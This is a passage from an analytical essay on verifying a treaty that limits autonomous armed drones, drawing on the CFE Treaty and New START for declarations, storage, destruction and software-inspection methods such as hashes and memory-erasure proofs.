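- It gives the operator adequate information and as much time as possible to stop a mistaken attack.

A Phalanx on a crewed frigate meets the conditions on people aboard and supervision. The same gun on an uncrewed patrol boat fails the first condition because there is nobody aboard to protect. The condition on waiting is stricter than the Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences, because the crew could not leave the gun in automatic mode while a threat was still minutes away. Phalanx can also fire at crewed aircraft, so the parties would have to exempt the gun for one task and restrict it for another. The difference between the two uses is again in the gun's settings.

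Gubrud and Altmann expect that narrow, clearly defined exemptions would not be particularly difficult to verify. This seems right for large guns bolted to ships, since a state can list them ship by ship. Interceptor drones, which ram or shoot down other drones, are harder because a small aircraft that can chase down a drone may also be able to attack a lorry, and a state could build far more of them than its defence requires.

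The CFE Treaty left several groups of weapons outside its limits, including those in manufacture, in research, in museums or awaiting export. But a state that reported unusually high numbers in these groups in more than two successive yearly exchanges had to explain them if another party asked. Internal security forces could hold up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the limits, and any above that number counted. A drone agreement could likewise cap exempt interceptors and count any excess as ordinary weapons.

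### What a baseline declaration contains

Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal would require each party to declare the existing weapons it will destroy and the programmes it will end when the treaty comes into force. The programmes matter because a state that scraps its drones but keeps the project that wrote their target-selection software still has the code, the test records and the engineers. The treaty body would also keep a register of all remotely operated weapons, so the weapons that stay in use would be recorded too.

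The proposal does not specify the form of the declaration, for which the CFE Treaty is the best model. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990), each state told every other party its total holdings by type and broke them down by place. For each unit with tanks, artillery or other weapons limited by the treaty, it reported the unit's name, its peacetime location with coordinates, and the numbers it held. It did the same for storage sites, repair workshops, training establishments, airfields, and sites where weapons were awaiting destruction or disposal. If a declared site lost all its weapons but the armed forces still used it, the state had to keep reporting its location for three years, so the others knew where weapons might reappear.

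States exchanged the data when they signed the treaty and had 90 days to correct it. They exchanged it again after the treaty entered into force, and every December after that. If a unit's holdings in one category changed by 10 percent or more between exchanges, the state had five days to report it. Each state was responsible for its own figures, and receiving another state's figures did not imply accepting them.

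The figures also determined how much a state had to give up. Write *H₁* for the holdings it declared at signature, *H₂* for those it declared when the treaty entered into force, and *M* for the maximum it was allowed to keep. Leaving later adjustments aside, the number it had to remove, *W*, was at least

*W* = max(*H₁*, *H₂*) − *M*.

Taking the larger of the two declarations stopped a state from reducing its obligation by removing weapons from its declared holdings between the two dates, but it did not help if both declarations were too low.

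States described each type with photographs from the side, front and top, taken with a striped measuring rod in the picture, and with data such as weight and gun calibre. Versions with no significant visible difference did not need their own photographs. This exemption was a sensible way to save work for tanks, but for drones it would leave out the difference between autonomous and remotely operated versions.

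A drone declaration therefore needs two further entries. The first is a unique identifier for each airframe, such as a serial number. The CFE exchange reported numbers by type and place, so other states could learn that a base had 50 weapons but not whether they were the same 50 as the year before. The second is the software version, which a state could declare without handing over source code by giving the treaty body a hash of the program file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Gubrud and Altmann propose hashes for sealing records of attacks, and the same technique works for programs. A matching hash proves that the file is the one declared, but it does not reveal what the program does.

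### The declaration in the invented example

If a type of drone has an autonomous mode, the invented agreement counts every drone of that type. Each party may keep 100 of these drones in service, provided that crews fly them only by remote control. One state owns 500, so it must withdraw 400, which it sends to four storage sites. Every figure in its declaration is an assumption, and the declaration might read as follows.

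| Entry | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| Type | Model 1, an armed drone that dives onto its target. It has a remote mode and an autonomous mode that finds and attacks armoured vehicles |
| Appearance | Photographs from the side, front and top, with a scale. Length 2.4 m, wingspan 3 m, launch weight 120 kg, warhead 25 kg |
| Total | 500 |
| History | 620 built, 80 used up in tests and training, 40 exported |
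| Withdrawn | 400, with 100 at each of storage sites A, B, C and D, and the coordinates of each site |
| In service | 100, under remote control only, with 50 at each of bases E and F, and the names of their units |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers 1 to 500, listed by site |
| Software | Version 4.2 on all 500, containing both modes, with the hash of the installed file. Autonomous mode switched off on the 100 in service |
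| Programmes | One project to improve autonomous target selection, which ends when the agreement enters into force, and the places that hold its code and test records |
| Other holdings | None in research, awaiting export, or with police or border forces |
| Dates | Correct on 1 January. Corrections within 90 days, then a new declaration every year |

The history row extends a CFE rule that required states to report each year how many weapons had entered and left service. The neighbour can use the row to check that 620 − 80 − 40 = 500. If the country that bought the 40 exported drones has also joined the agreement, its own declaration should show them.

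Inspectors could check much of the table with a tape measure, a camera and a list of serial numbers. They could not check "under remote control only" this way, because it is a promise about how crews will behave, and all 100 drones still have the autonomous mode.

### How declarations fail

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks declarations for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. The declaration in the example could be incorrect or incomplete.

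**Undeclared stock.** Suppose the state has 560 drones but declares 500. It then withdraws 400 instead of 460 and keeps 60 that nobody counts. Inspectors could visit all six declared sites and find every number correct. Hidden tanks are difficult to use because they need crews, workshops and training areas, and the CFE Treaty's parties had to declare their command structure down to the brigade or regiment, but sixty drones in crates need only a warehouse. The treaty also forbade concealment from other states' satellites, but that does not help much with drones, which are normally kept indoors. The history row offers a better chance of detecting the hidden drones, since the state would have to falsify factory, test and export records consistently.

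The number of weapons a state declares can truthfully fall even if it withdraws none. The UK Ministry of Defence (2014) reported that the number of Merlin helicopters it declared under the CFE Treaty had fallen from 28 to 17 in a year. The Royal Navy was gradually taking them over, and the treaty did not cover naval helicopters. The UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings* (2017) states that the figures do not represent any country's total holdings. If a drone agreement covered only the army and air force, a state could transfer drones to its navy or border guards and truthfully declare fewer.

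**Systems described as remotely operated.** Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control. Under the type rule, the neighbour would need evidence of only one version with an autonomous mode, perhaps from an export brochure or a test. Without such evidence, the state can leave the whole type off the list, so the rule also gives a state a reason to keep its autonomous mode secret before signature.

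The CFE Treaty partly solved this problem for vehicles that resembled the ones it limited. It called them look-alikes and left them outside the limits, but required states to declare them and supply photographs of the interior. One Soviet-designed carrier, the MT-LB, could become a look-alike if its owner removed the left-hand seats and welded the ammunition racks in place at six or more points, so that it could no longer carry an infantry squad. An inspector could open the door and see the difference. A remote-only drone would need a comparable hardware change, because photographs would not show a change to its software.

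A state might try to keep newly built drones outside an agreement by calling them Model 2 and describing them as a new reconnaissance aircraft. Photographs and dimensions would easily expose a simple change of name. The CFE Treaty required a state to notify the others when a new type or version entered service, and to supply its photographs and data. The parties then had at most 60 days to begin updating the treaty's list of types. But the joint commission that kept the list decided by consensus, so the owner could block the listing of its own weapon. A drone agreement would do better to count a disputed type as covered until the treaty body decides otherwise.

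Redesign is more troublesome than renaming because, if the agreement defines a type by weight, a manufacturer can build something slightly lighter. The CFE Treaty's negotiators anticipated this with tanks. An armoured vehicle with a 75-millimetre gun that was too light to be a battle tank still counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it weighed at least six tonnes. Drone designs change much faster than tank designs, so categories for drones would need more frequent revision.

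A baseline loses its value if the owner stops updating it. Russia suspended its implementation of the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007, and in 2014 the UK Ministry of Defence still had no Russian data to publish. Simonet (2025), who advised the French delegation during attempts to save the treaty, asks in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* whether it could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine, but as the title indicates, he does not expect its revival. The treaty's forms remain a good model, but they could not keep a party in the data exchange once it wanted to leave.

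**Small drones are too numerous to tag.** A tag is a tamper-resistant label that ties an airframe to its entry in the declaration. Assuming each tag takes five minutes to attach and record, one inspector could tag the example's 500 drones in about 42 hours. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million small drones, and tagging a million would take one inspector more than 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 working years. Armies would use up many of the drones before the inspector finished. Even in the example, if the unit at base E used up five of its 50 drones in an exercise, the change would reach the CFE Treaty's 10 percent threshold and the state would have to send a notice.

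The parties could limit declarations to drones above a certain weight, but this would leave out the small anti-personnel swarms that CNAS uses as its example and give manufacturers a reason to put autonomy into smaller airframes. A complete ban on arming small drones is easier to check than a limit, because inspectors would not need a list and any armed one they found would be a violation. But the states that build small drones by the million are the least likely to accept such a ban.

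## Choosing between storage, conversion and destruction

A declaration settles how many weapons a state must withdraw. The parties also have to agree on what the state does to each weapon, because that determines how easily it could return it to service. The treaties on tanks and bombers contain procedures for storage, decommissioning, conversion and destruction, which become harder to undo roughly in that order. Negotiators designed these procedures for large, expensive machines, and some of the rules work badly for small drones.

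### Storage

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) included rules for weapons that an alliance could own but not field. An alliance that kept its full allowance of 20,000 tanks had to put 3,500 of them in designated permanent storage sites, and a tank stored anywhere else counted as active. Each site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. The owner could have workshops and warehouses inside the fence but no firing ranges or training areas, and could station only guards, site staff and maintenance crews there.

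*Article IX*, part of an article-by-article commentary on the treaty, gives two reasons for these rules. NATO wanted to protect the American right to keep large stocks of equipment in Germany. It also wanted fewer weapons in active units, because stored ones are less ready for a surprise attack. But a state could still put a storage site next to an active unit.

Stored weapons could leave their sites under three rules:

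- For maintenance, repair or modification, a state could take out 10 percent of the weapons of each category at a site, or 10 weapons, whichever was less, without telling anyone.
- For any other purpose, it had to give the other parties 42 days' notice of the numbers and types, the dates, and where it would take the weapons and why. It had to return them within 42 days, unless they had gone to a factory for rebuilding.
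- Each alliance could have at most 550 tanks out on notice at one time, which is about 16 percent of 3,500.

Suppose a drone agreement copied the rule on maintenance. If *nᵢ* is the number of drones at site *i*, the number that a state could have outside its fences without notice is

*N* = Σ min(10, *r*(*nᵢ*/10)),

where *r* rounds up to the next even number, as the treaty did. The state in the invented example keeps 100 drones at each of four sites, so *N* is 40. If it put all 400 in one depot, *N* would be 10, and if it scattered them over 40 sites with 10 drones each, *N* would be 80. A worried neighbour should therefore ask for few, large depots. It should also object to the word "modification", which would let the owner send 40 drones at a time to a workshop for new target-selection software.

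The notice period helps only if the owner respects it. A state preparing an attack would probably give no notice, and its neighbour would have to spot the empty sheds. The CFE Treaty also let its parties replace stored weapons with newer ones, as long as they told the others when the replacement began. That did little harm with tanks, which armies keep for decades, but drone models change so quickly that a state could use such a clause to keep 400 of the latest type in its depots indefinitely.

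### Decommissioning

Decommissioning was a temporary status under Article IX of the CFE Treaty. A state could take a weapon out of service without destroying it first, and the weapon then stopped counting against the treaty's limits. The state still had to dispose of it later, either by an agreed procedure or by moving it out of the treaty area. Decommissioned weapons did not count as "reduced", the treaty's term for weapons that a state had destroyed or otherwise disposed of by an agreed procedure. A state that had promised to reduce 1,000 tanks and decommissioned 100 still had 1,000 to reduce.

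Decommissioning was meant to help armies modernise, according to the *Article IX* commentary. An army at its limit could not bring in a new tank until an old one had gone, so its units would have been short of tanks while it scrapped the old ones. Decommissioning allowed the new tanks to arrive first. To stop states from building up a hidden reserve, the treaty capped decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal at 1 percent of a state's holdings or 250 weapons, whichever was greater. No more than 200 of the 250 could be ground weapons and no more than 50 could be aircraft and helicopters. The state could keep them at no more than eight declared sites, which inspectors could visit, and they had to be distinguishable from other equipment there.

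The limit on decommissioned weapons is 1 percent of holdings or 250, whichever is greater. A state with 50,000 weapons could keep 500, while the state in the example could keep 250, because 1 percent of its 500 drones is only 5. If a drone agreement copied the flat figure without the sub-limit on aircraft, a state allowed 100 drones in service could keep another 250 airframes uncounted in a yard. A percentage alone would be safer. The rule that decommissioned weapons must still be converted or destroyed is worth copying. Under that rule, if the state in the example decommissioned all 400 drones, it would still have to convert or destroy them.

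### Conversion

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, limited long-range nuclear missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. Either side could remove a bomber from the count by converting it to carry only conventional weapons. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a text for the US Senate, explains that the owner had to make the bomber incapable of using nuclear arms, or a launcher incapable of launching the missiles, in a way that the other side could confirm.

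The owner could follow a listed procedure or invent its own. If it invented one, the other side could ask for a discussion and a demonstration, but the owner could keep working in the meantime. The first time it converted a weapon of a given type, the owner had to exhibit the converted weapon on site and point out the features that distinguished it from unconverted ones. Each converted bomber then stayed on the ground at a viewing site for 30 days, open to inspection, before the owner could fly it on conventional missions.

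The word "incapable" does not specify how long the weapon will stay that way. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation study (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), describes how this caused trouble under START, the 1991 predecessor of New START. Russia worried that the United States could, with time and effort, convert its bombers back. The two sides never fully agreed on the matter, and a similar argument followed under New START over Trident missile launchers and B-52H bombers, but both treaties kept working.

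The CFE Treaty's conversion rules were much stricter. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), a state could turn some of its tanks into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines or any of eleven other civilian machines. It could convert up to 5.7 percent of its permitted tank holdings, capped at 750 tanks, or 150 tanks if that was more. Before conversion, workers had to remove the turret, cut the gun and slice off the top of the hull from the front to the middle of the turret opening. If the state then decided not to finish the conversion, it had to destroy the remains of the tank. Converted vehicles could not return to the armed forces.

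A state that wants to convert autonomous drones would probably ask for the New START version, because it leaves the drones in military use under remote control. It is hard to find a physical change that removes a drone's ability to choose targets but not its ability to fly. A manufacturer could fit a computer too weak to recognise vehicles in a video image, but technicians could later replace it with a stronger one. The CFE protocol's rules for museum pieces suggest a remedy. The owner of a tank on display had to either remove the engine and damage its mounts so that nobody could refit it, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. Technicians could likewise set the weak computer in resin, so that an inspector who opened the hatch would see that nobody had replaced it.

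A converted drone could still take part in an autonomous attack, because conversion deals only with the computer on board. Its crew flies it over a radio link, and a program on the ground could use the same link to choose targets and steer the drone into them with no person involved.

### Destruction

The CFE protocol offered four ways to destroy a tank. The most detailed was severing, which took seven steps:

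1. Remove the equipment on the chassis that operates the weapons.
2. Remove the turret.
3. Weld the breech, where the crew loads the gun, shut in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring around it.
4. Cut the gun tube no more than 100 millimetres from that ring.
5. Cut off one of the two pivots on which the gun tilts, together with its mount in the turret.
6. Cut two sections out of the rim of the hull opening where the turret sits, each spanning at least 60 degrees.
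7. Cut away the parts of both hull sides that hold the final drives, the last gears before the tracks.

Each cut ruins something that a repair shop could not easily replace. A new gun would have no pivot to rest on, a new turret no complete ring to turn in, and a new engine could not drive the tracks. A state could also blow up the tank with charges in set places, crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower, or drop a heavy steel ball on it until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. Most states used cutting torches. Poland smashed much of its equipment with an eight-ton wrecking ball because it was cheap.

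An owner could destroy a combat aircraft by cutting the fuselage into three, just ahead of the cockpit and through the central wing area, or by crushing it until its height, width or length had shrunk by 30 percent. New START required less for heavy bombers, which an owner could eliminate by severing a wing or the tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two. The owner then left the pieces in the open for 60 days so that the other side's satellites could see them.

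Both treaties required cuts away from assembly joints, where the manufacturer had fastened large sections together, because mechanics could bolt a wing back on if the owner had only detached it at the joint. The rule is even more important for small drones. Crews may take them apart for transport, so a drone with its wings detached at the joints might still be in service.

The CFE protocol's aircraft rules have a weakness that hardly mattered for bombers but would matter for small drones. A state had to present only the fuselage of a combat aircraft, and it could keep and use any part that the procedure did not list. A jet's fuselage is a large, intricate structure that takes a specialised factory to build. A small drone's fuselage may be a plastic or composite shell, worth less than the sensor, computer, engine or warhead. A state could therefore comply by stripping 400 drones, cutting up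 the shells and fitting the saved parts into new ones. To prevent this, negotiators would need to require the owner to bring the valuable parts to the cutting site too, as the CFE protocol did with a tank's gun.

A state could also use the drones up. The CFE protocol allowed each state to dispose of up to 200 combat aircraft by flying them as targets and shooting them down, and under New START the launch of a missile removed it from the count. This would suit a drone designed to destroy itself on its target. But 400 launches would give the crews a lot of practice and the manufacturer a lot of test data. An agreement could limit this benefit by requiring the owner to use the drones only as targets, unarmed and under remote control.

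### Degrees of irreversibility

Destroying every weapon of one type may not stop countries from building that type again. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia later developed a new one, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues report that the United States and Russia now plan to deploy such missiles again. Neither had to reassemble scrapped missiles, because the treaty had let them keep building missiles of similar range for ships and aircraft.

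Scholars therefore define irreversibility by a state's ability to rearm, whatever happens to the original weapons. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) uses nuclear politics scholar Hassan Elbahtimy's definition of irreversibility as a quality of a disarmament or arms control process that limits the capacity to rearm, including by rebuilding parts of a weapons programme. Because this limit can be loose or tight, Elbahtimy recommends working to enhance irreversibility rather than trying to achieve it completely.

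The usual criteria of cost, difficulty, time and risk of detection come from a 2018 paper by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states with and without nuclear weapons. These criteria can favour different options. A state that scraps its stored drones must pay to replace them, but its neighbour may find it harder to notice a busy factory building replacements than lorries taking stored drones out of a depot.

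Mayhew and colleagues rated nine steps towards nuclear disarmament as having a limited, moderate or significant effect on irreversibility. They rated removing warheads from missiles and aircraft as limited, because it is technically easy to undo. They rated destroying the pits, the shaped cores of nuclear weapons, as moderate, because a state that kept its pit factory could produce an appreciable number again in months to a year. Destroying the factory as well raised the rating to significant, because producing pits again would then take several years. Destroying all plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, including civilian ones, would add five to ten years or more.

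These are expert estimates for a state trying to build ten or more nuclear weapons, but their order is still instructive because the largest gains come from closing the places that make the weapon. According to the study, states rarely go that far because the measures that give the most confidence are usually the least feasible, as they cost the most and require the most intrusive inspections. Closing all enrichment plants would leave many countries without fuel for their nuclear power stations, and Mayhew and colleagues don't expect governments to accept it.

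The trade-off is worse for drones. The factory that built the 400 withdrawn drones may also build the remotely operated ones that the agreement allows, and perhaps civilian drones too, so no government is likely to close it. The feasible steps are therefore all comparable to removing warheads or destroying pits while the factory keeps running, and a drone is much easier to build than a pit. Still, Mayhew and colleagues expect several measures together to make withdrawal much harder to reverse than each would alone.

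### The case for keeping a way back

Governments often don't want their reductions to be permanent, which Rodgers and Williams call the irreversibility paradox. Negotiators want an agreement to last, but each state also wants to be able to respond if its situation gets worse, so they write exits into the text. Nearly all arms control treaties allow a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Rodgers and Williams argue that most states would not sign without this clause.

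Rodgers and Williams compare six agreements and conclude that the more flexible ones lasted longer, but their evidence is weak. They chose the six to be as varied as possible, and by their own account only the convention banning biological weapons is still in force and working relatively well. The INF Treaty had the same withdrawal clause as that convention but collapsed. Their cases better support another of their findings, that states keep to a limit mainly while they have no use for what they gave up. They quote the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, who attributes the success of limits on producing plutonium for weapons to a lack of demand for more.

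States also have a financial reason to prefer reversible steps, because a state that destroys its weapons may have to buy new ones if relations break down. Giving up weapons with several uses is an especially large loss. Mayhew and colleagues think that nuclear-armed states would probably refuse outright to convert or eliminate all missiles and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, because these also carry conventional ones. An owner of drones that can fly reconnaissance as well as attack would make the same objection.

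In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state who worked on nonproliferation, argues that irreversibility in the strong sense is "simply a fiction". People built nuclear weapons from scratch once and could do so again much more easily, since everyone now knows it is possible. He finds it dishonest to demand something no state can deliver.

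Most of the people Ford criticises would accept his premise, so this part of the dispute is largely about the word "irreversible". Mayhew and colleagues write that no nuclear disarmament is truly irreversible on purely technical grounds, and Ford concedes that the difficulty, duration and expense of rearming are interesting questions of degree.

Ford's other argument is more substantial. When the United States cut its nuclear arsenal after the Cold War, it kept some of the withdrawn warheads intact in storage as insurance. Ford believes that without this reserve it would have reduced its deployed weapons much more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. He also suspects that the later decline of its weapons factories encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, because they knew the United States would struggle to keep up. By this reasoning, keeping the ability to restore withdrawn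 weapons or build new ones can make deeper cuts possible and deter others from cheating.

A state may store 400 intact drones as insurance, but its neighbour can't tell whether they are a precaution or the first wave of an attack. The argument for a reserve is also weaker for drones than for warheads. The United States valued its stored warheads because it could not quickly make new ones. A state with a working drone factory can build more drones, so it gains less from keeping a reserve. For the same reason, its neighbour gains less from having the stored drones destroyed. Destroying them would mainly remove the fastest route to a surprise attack.

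### What each method does to 400 drones

No published source gives the cost of withdrawing a drone, so the comparison rests on assumptions. Suppose that each drone cost $100,000: $45,000 for the sensor and computer, $25,000 for the airframe and engine, $15,000 for the warhead, and $15,000 for assembly and testing. Suppose also that storing a complete drone costs $500 a year, that a technician costs $100 an hour, and that removing a warhead takes two hours of work, removing the computer and sensor takes four, and cutting up an airframe takes one. The figures in the table follow from these assumptions and cover all 400 drones.

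| Method | What is left | Cost of doing it | What an outsider can see | What spare parts undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store complete drones | 400 working weapons | $200,000 a year | By satellite, the fence and traffic at the gates. On a visit, drones to count | No parts are missing |
| Remove warheads | Drones that can still fly and find targets | $80,000 | By satellite, nothing. On a visit, empty warhead bays | Everything, for $6 million if the owner must buy new warheads |
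| Remove computers and sensors | Airframes with engines and warheads | $160,000 | By satellite, nothing. On a visit, empty slots behind a hatch | Everything, for $18 million if the owner must buy new ones |
| Sever airframes | Scrap, and any parts the owner kept | $40,000 | By satellite, perhaps rows of pieces. On a visit, the cuts and serial numbers | Nothing on the cut airframe. New ones for the saved parts cost $16 million with assembly, or $40 million for complete drones |

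Removing the warheads achieves the least. The drones can still find targets, so they could scout for other weapons. The 100 drones that stay in service use the same warhead, which gives the owner a legitimate reason to keep buying it. Inspectors could monitor the 400 removed warheads in storage, but they could not easily tell whether new warheads were meant for the 100 drones in service or the 400 withdrawn ones.

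Removing the computer and sensor directly disables the restricted function. It also destroys the most value, provided that the owner must hand over or crush the parts. But if the computer is an ordinary commercial board, replacing it could cost much less than the table suggests. The drones still in service also give the owner a legitimate reason to keep spare parts. If it keeps 30 spare sets of electronics (an assumed figure), it can restore 30 withdrawn drones without buying anything, so the parties would need to cap spares as well as drones. None of these methods affects copies of the target-selection software, which the owner could load into any replacement.

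Cutting up the airframes is the cheapest procedure, and the only one that leaves no drone to repair. It would be less visible from space than the destruction of a bomber. A 2.4-metre fuselage would be eight pixels long in an image from a satellite that resolves details of 30 centimetres (another assumption). The image might show pieces on the ground but not whether the cuts avoided the joints, so someone would have to inspect them on site. If the owner kept the electronics, engines and warheads, restoring the force would cost it less than if it had destroyed only the electronics and left the airframes whole.

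The table also qualifies the argument that reversible steps save money. Ten years of storage would cost $2 million, while all three physical procedures together would cost $280,000. Storage is cheaper only for a state that expects to want the drones again, since destruction would write off weapons worth $40 million when new. A neighbour could therefore take an owner's insistence on paying for storage as a sign that it may want the drones back.

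The best procedure would probably combine the methods. At a declared site, the owner would present each drone complete, with its serial number, computer, sensor, engine and warhead. Technicians would remove the warhead for separate disposal, crush the electronics and the engine, and cut the fuselage in three places away from the joints. Drones would be stored only until they could be destroyed.

That wait could provide the hedge that Ford wants. The CFE Treaty's parties had 40 months to complete their reductions, in three phases. If the invented agreement worked in a similar way and two rivals each had 400 drones to withdraw, each could destroy one depot of 100 at a time and start on the next only after the other had done the same. If one of them stopped after its second depot, the other would still have 200 intact drones. Each side's reserve would shrink as it saw the other's drones cut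 up, and neither would have to destroy its last 100 until the other was also down to its last 100.

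## Removing the software that lets a weapon attack on its own

In the invented example, crushing the electronics would work for the 400 drones that must leave service, but not for the 100 that may stay, because their crews need working electronics to fly them by remote control. For those 100, the agreement would have to remove whatever lets them attack on their own, which is mostly software, and leave the rest of the drone usable.

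### Which parts an autonomous attack needs

In an autonomous drone attack, a sensor such as a camera sends images to an onboard computer, which runs a recognition model, a program trained on many examples. The model labels the objects in each image, marks where they are and scores how well each one matches its label. A rule picks a target from these results and passes it to the fire-control code, which arms the warhead and sends the drone into its dive. When the drone is operated remotely, the pilot looks at the image and gives the command.

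| Part | Does remote operation need it? |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Yes, because the pilot sees through it |
| Onboard computer | Yes, though a weak one is enough if the drone only has to fly and send video |
| Recognition model | No, though it can point out targets to the pilot and guide the final approach |
| Fire-control code | Yes |
| Link from recognition to trigger | No |

The link between target recognition and attack is the only part that remote operation doesn't need, and it can be a few lines of code, such as an instruction to attack any object that scores above a threshold.

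Many remotely operated drones already have the other parts of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian engineers add AI to an ordinary first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, by attaching a module that sometimes consists of a camera and a chip, according to a speaker in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS. One such module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, completes a strike on a target the operator has selected even if jamming cuts the radio link, according to Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026). The company says the module raises mission success two- to fourfold and costs about 10 percent of the drone's price. It is now testing modules for full autonomy.

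The module costs $50 to $100, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *Le Monde*. It has one mode for manual tracking, one for AI guidance, and one that uses an additional neural network against vehicles. At the front, one unit's first ten launches all hit their targets, while a pilot in another brigade counted about half of 20 as successful. An engineer there said that recognising people reliably would take better cameras. Negotiators could therefore try to limit cameras, but pilots also want good ones.

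### Can inspectors show that a drone has no autonomous mode?

If an autonomous drone differs from a remotely operated one only in its software, inspectors would have to examine that software. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could then quickly load a modified version. Altmann therefore still holds, as he and Gubrud concluded in 2013, that inspectors have practically no way to confirm in advance that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. He would instead have them check records of each attack afterwards.

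Either secrecy or later changes to the software would be enough to defeat an inspection. Answering Altmann therefore requires overcoming both obstacles or showing that the hardware does differ.

Mittelsteadt suggested that inspectors look for AI chips, processors designed for the many parallel calculations that recognition models require. They can do this without reading any code. He expected large drones to need such chips to react fast enough, but conceded that an ordinary processor might be enough for a small one. Removing the chip would also remove the guidance that helps a remotely operated drone finish its attack under jamming. If that guidance improves results anywhere near as much as The Fourth Law says, an army that faces jammers will not give it up. Altmann's premise therefore holds for small drones, and for any larger drone whose owner may keep this guidance.

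Everyone in this debate expects states to refuse full access to their code. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) adds that access might not help much, because even well-documented software is hard to interpret and an owner could disguise or encrypt it. Türkiye's September 2026 reservation on sharing source code suggests that governments have not become more willing to share it.

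Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting much less. He points out that inspectors care mainly about the drone subsystem that releases weapons. They could treat the rest of the drone as a closed box, assume that it contains AI, and examine only where the release subsystem gets its instructions. A short piece of code, which he calls a checkpoint, would pass a command to fire to that subsystem only if the command came from a human source. Inspectors would have to understand the checkpoint but not the recognition model.

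This answers much of the secrecy objection for a drone that drops bombs or fires missiles. It fits the example's drones less well because they attack by diving onto the target, so the navigation software also steers the attack. The checkpoint would have to guard the signal that arms the warhead, and even then a program at the ground station could send that signal without a person. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that engineers did not design current systems this way and that many subsystems are too interconnected to separate, so his proposal suits future drones better than those a state must deal with now.

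**Changes after inspection.** Mittelsteadt agrees with Altmann that an owner could change the software immediately after an inspection, but he proposes ways to detect the change. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved code and compare it with the hash of the installed code at the next visit. A device on the drone could also compute the hash regularly and transmit it. Another sensor could pick up the faint radio emissions that electronics give off while running code, and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. A nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time in research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But chips' emissions change with age, and radar jammers and power lines could interfere, so the method would probably work better in a hangar than at the front.

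Altmann's conclusion still holds if "confirm" means being certain what the drone will do next week. The replies support a weaker claim, that inspectors could learn of a change after it happens. By Nitze's standard, this is useful only if they learn of it early enough to respond, but an owner may need just minutes to load a file.

### The American commission's judgment

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, reached the same technical conclusion in 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes arms control of AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable". The commission saw no feasible way for states to show one another whether a particular weapon is autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the underlying code at short notice, and states were unlikely to accept the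 risk this would pose to their own systems.

The commission also opposed a global ban for strategic reasons, so it had a motive to stress the difficulties. But Gubrud and Altmann, who want a ban, share its view of software inspection. The commission saw the problem as a reason against a treaty, while Gubrud proposed verifying human control over each use of force instead of inspecting the software.

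The commission did not regard the problem as permanent. It asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead work on technologies that would give other countries confidence in how a weapon works without revealing sensitive details. It also left open the possibility of rules for specific types of weapon, if those rules could be verified.

Much of the relevant research since then concerns agreements on large AI models, and its tools are designed for data centres. They would prove different things if engineers adapted them to drones.

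| Measure | What a successful check shows | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the AI chip | The drone has no specialised processor | Inspectors can check by looking |
| Proof of erasure | At that moment, a memory of known size held almost nothing except the inspectors' data | Researchers have timed seven methods on three small processors |
| Remote attestation | The drone started up with the declared software | Researchers have built prototypes on real processors, one of them for delivery drones |
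| Jointly signed updates | Both parties approved every program that the drone will run | Signature checks are commonplace, but a lock on weapons that needs a rival's signature exists only on paper |
| Sealed module | Nobody has opened the protected electronics | Designs exist for AI chips, not for drones |

### Proving that a memory is empty

Erasure avoids the secrecy problem because inspectors never see the program that they want gone. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to fill the device's memory with random data and then ask for a calculation on those data. In the earliest version, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, it works as follows:

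1. The inspectors' computer sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold.
2. The data overwrite whatever was there, including the old program.
3. The device calculates a short code from all the data. The last part of the data serves as the key, so the device cannot begin until everything has arrived.
4. The inspectors do the same calculation and compare the results.

Suppose the memory holds *M* bits and the owner tries to keep *s* bits of the old program. Then only *M* − *s* bits of the random data fit. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device would have to guess the other *s* bits, and its chance of guessing them all correctly is about 2⁻ˢ. For a 100-byte fragment, *s* is 800 and the chance is negligible.

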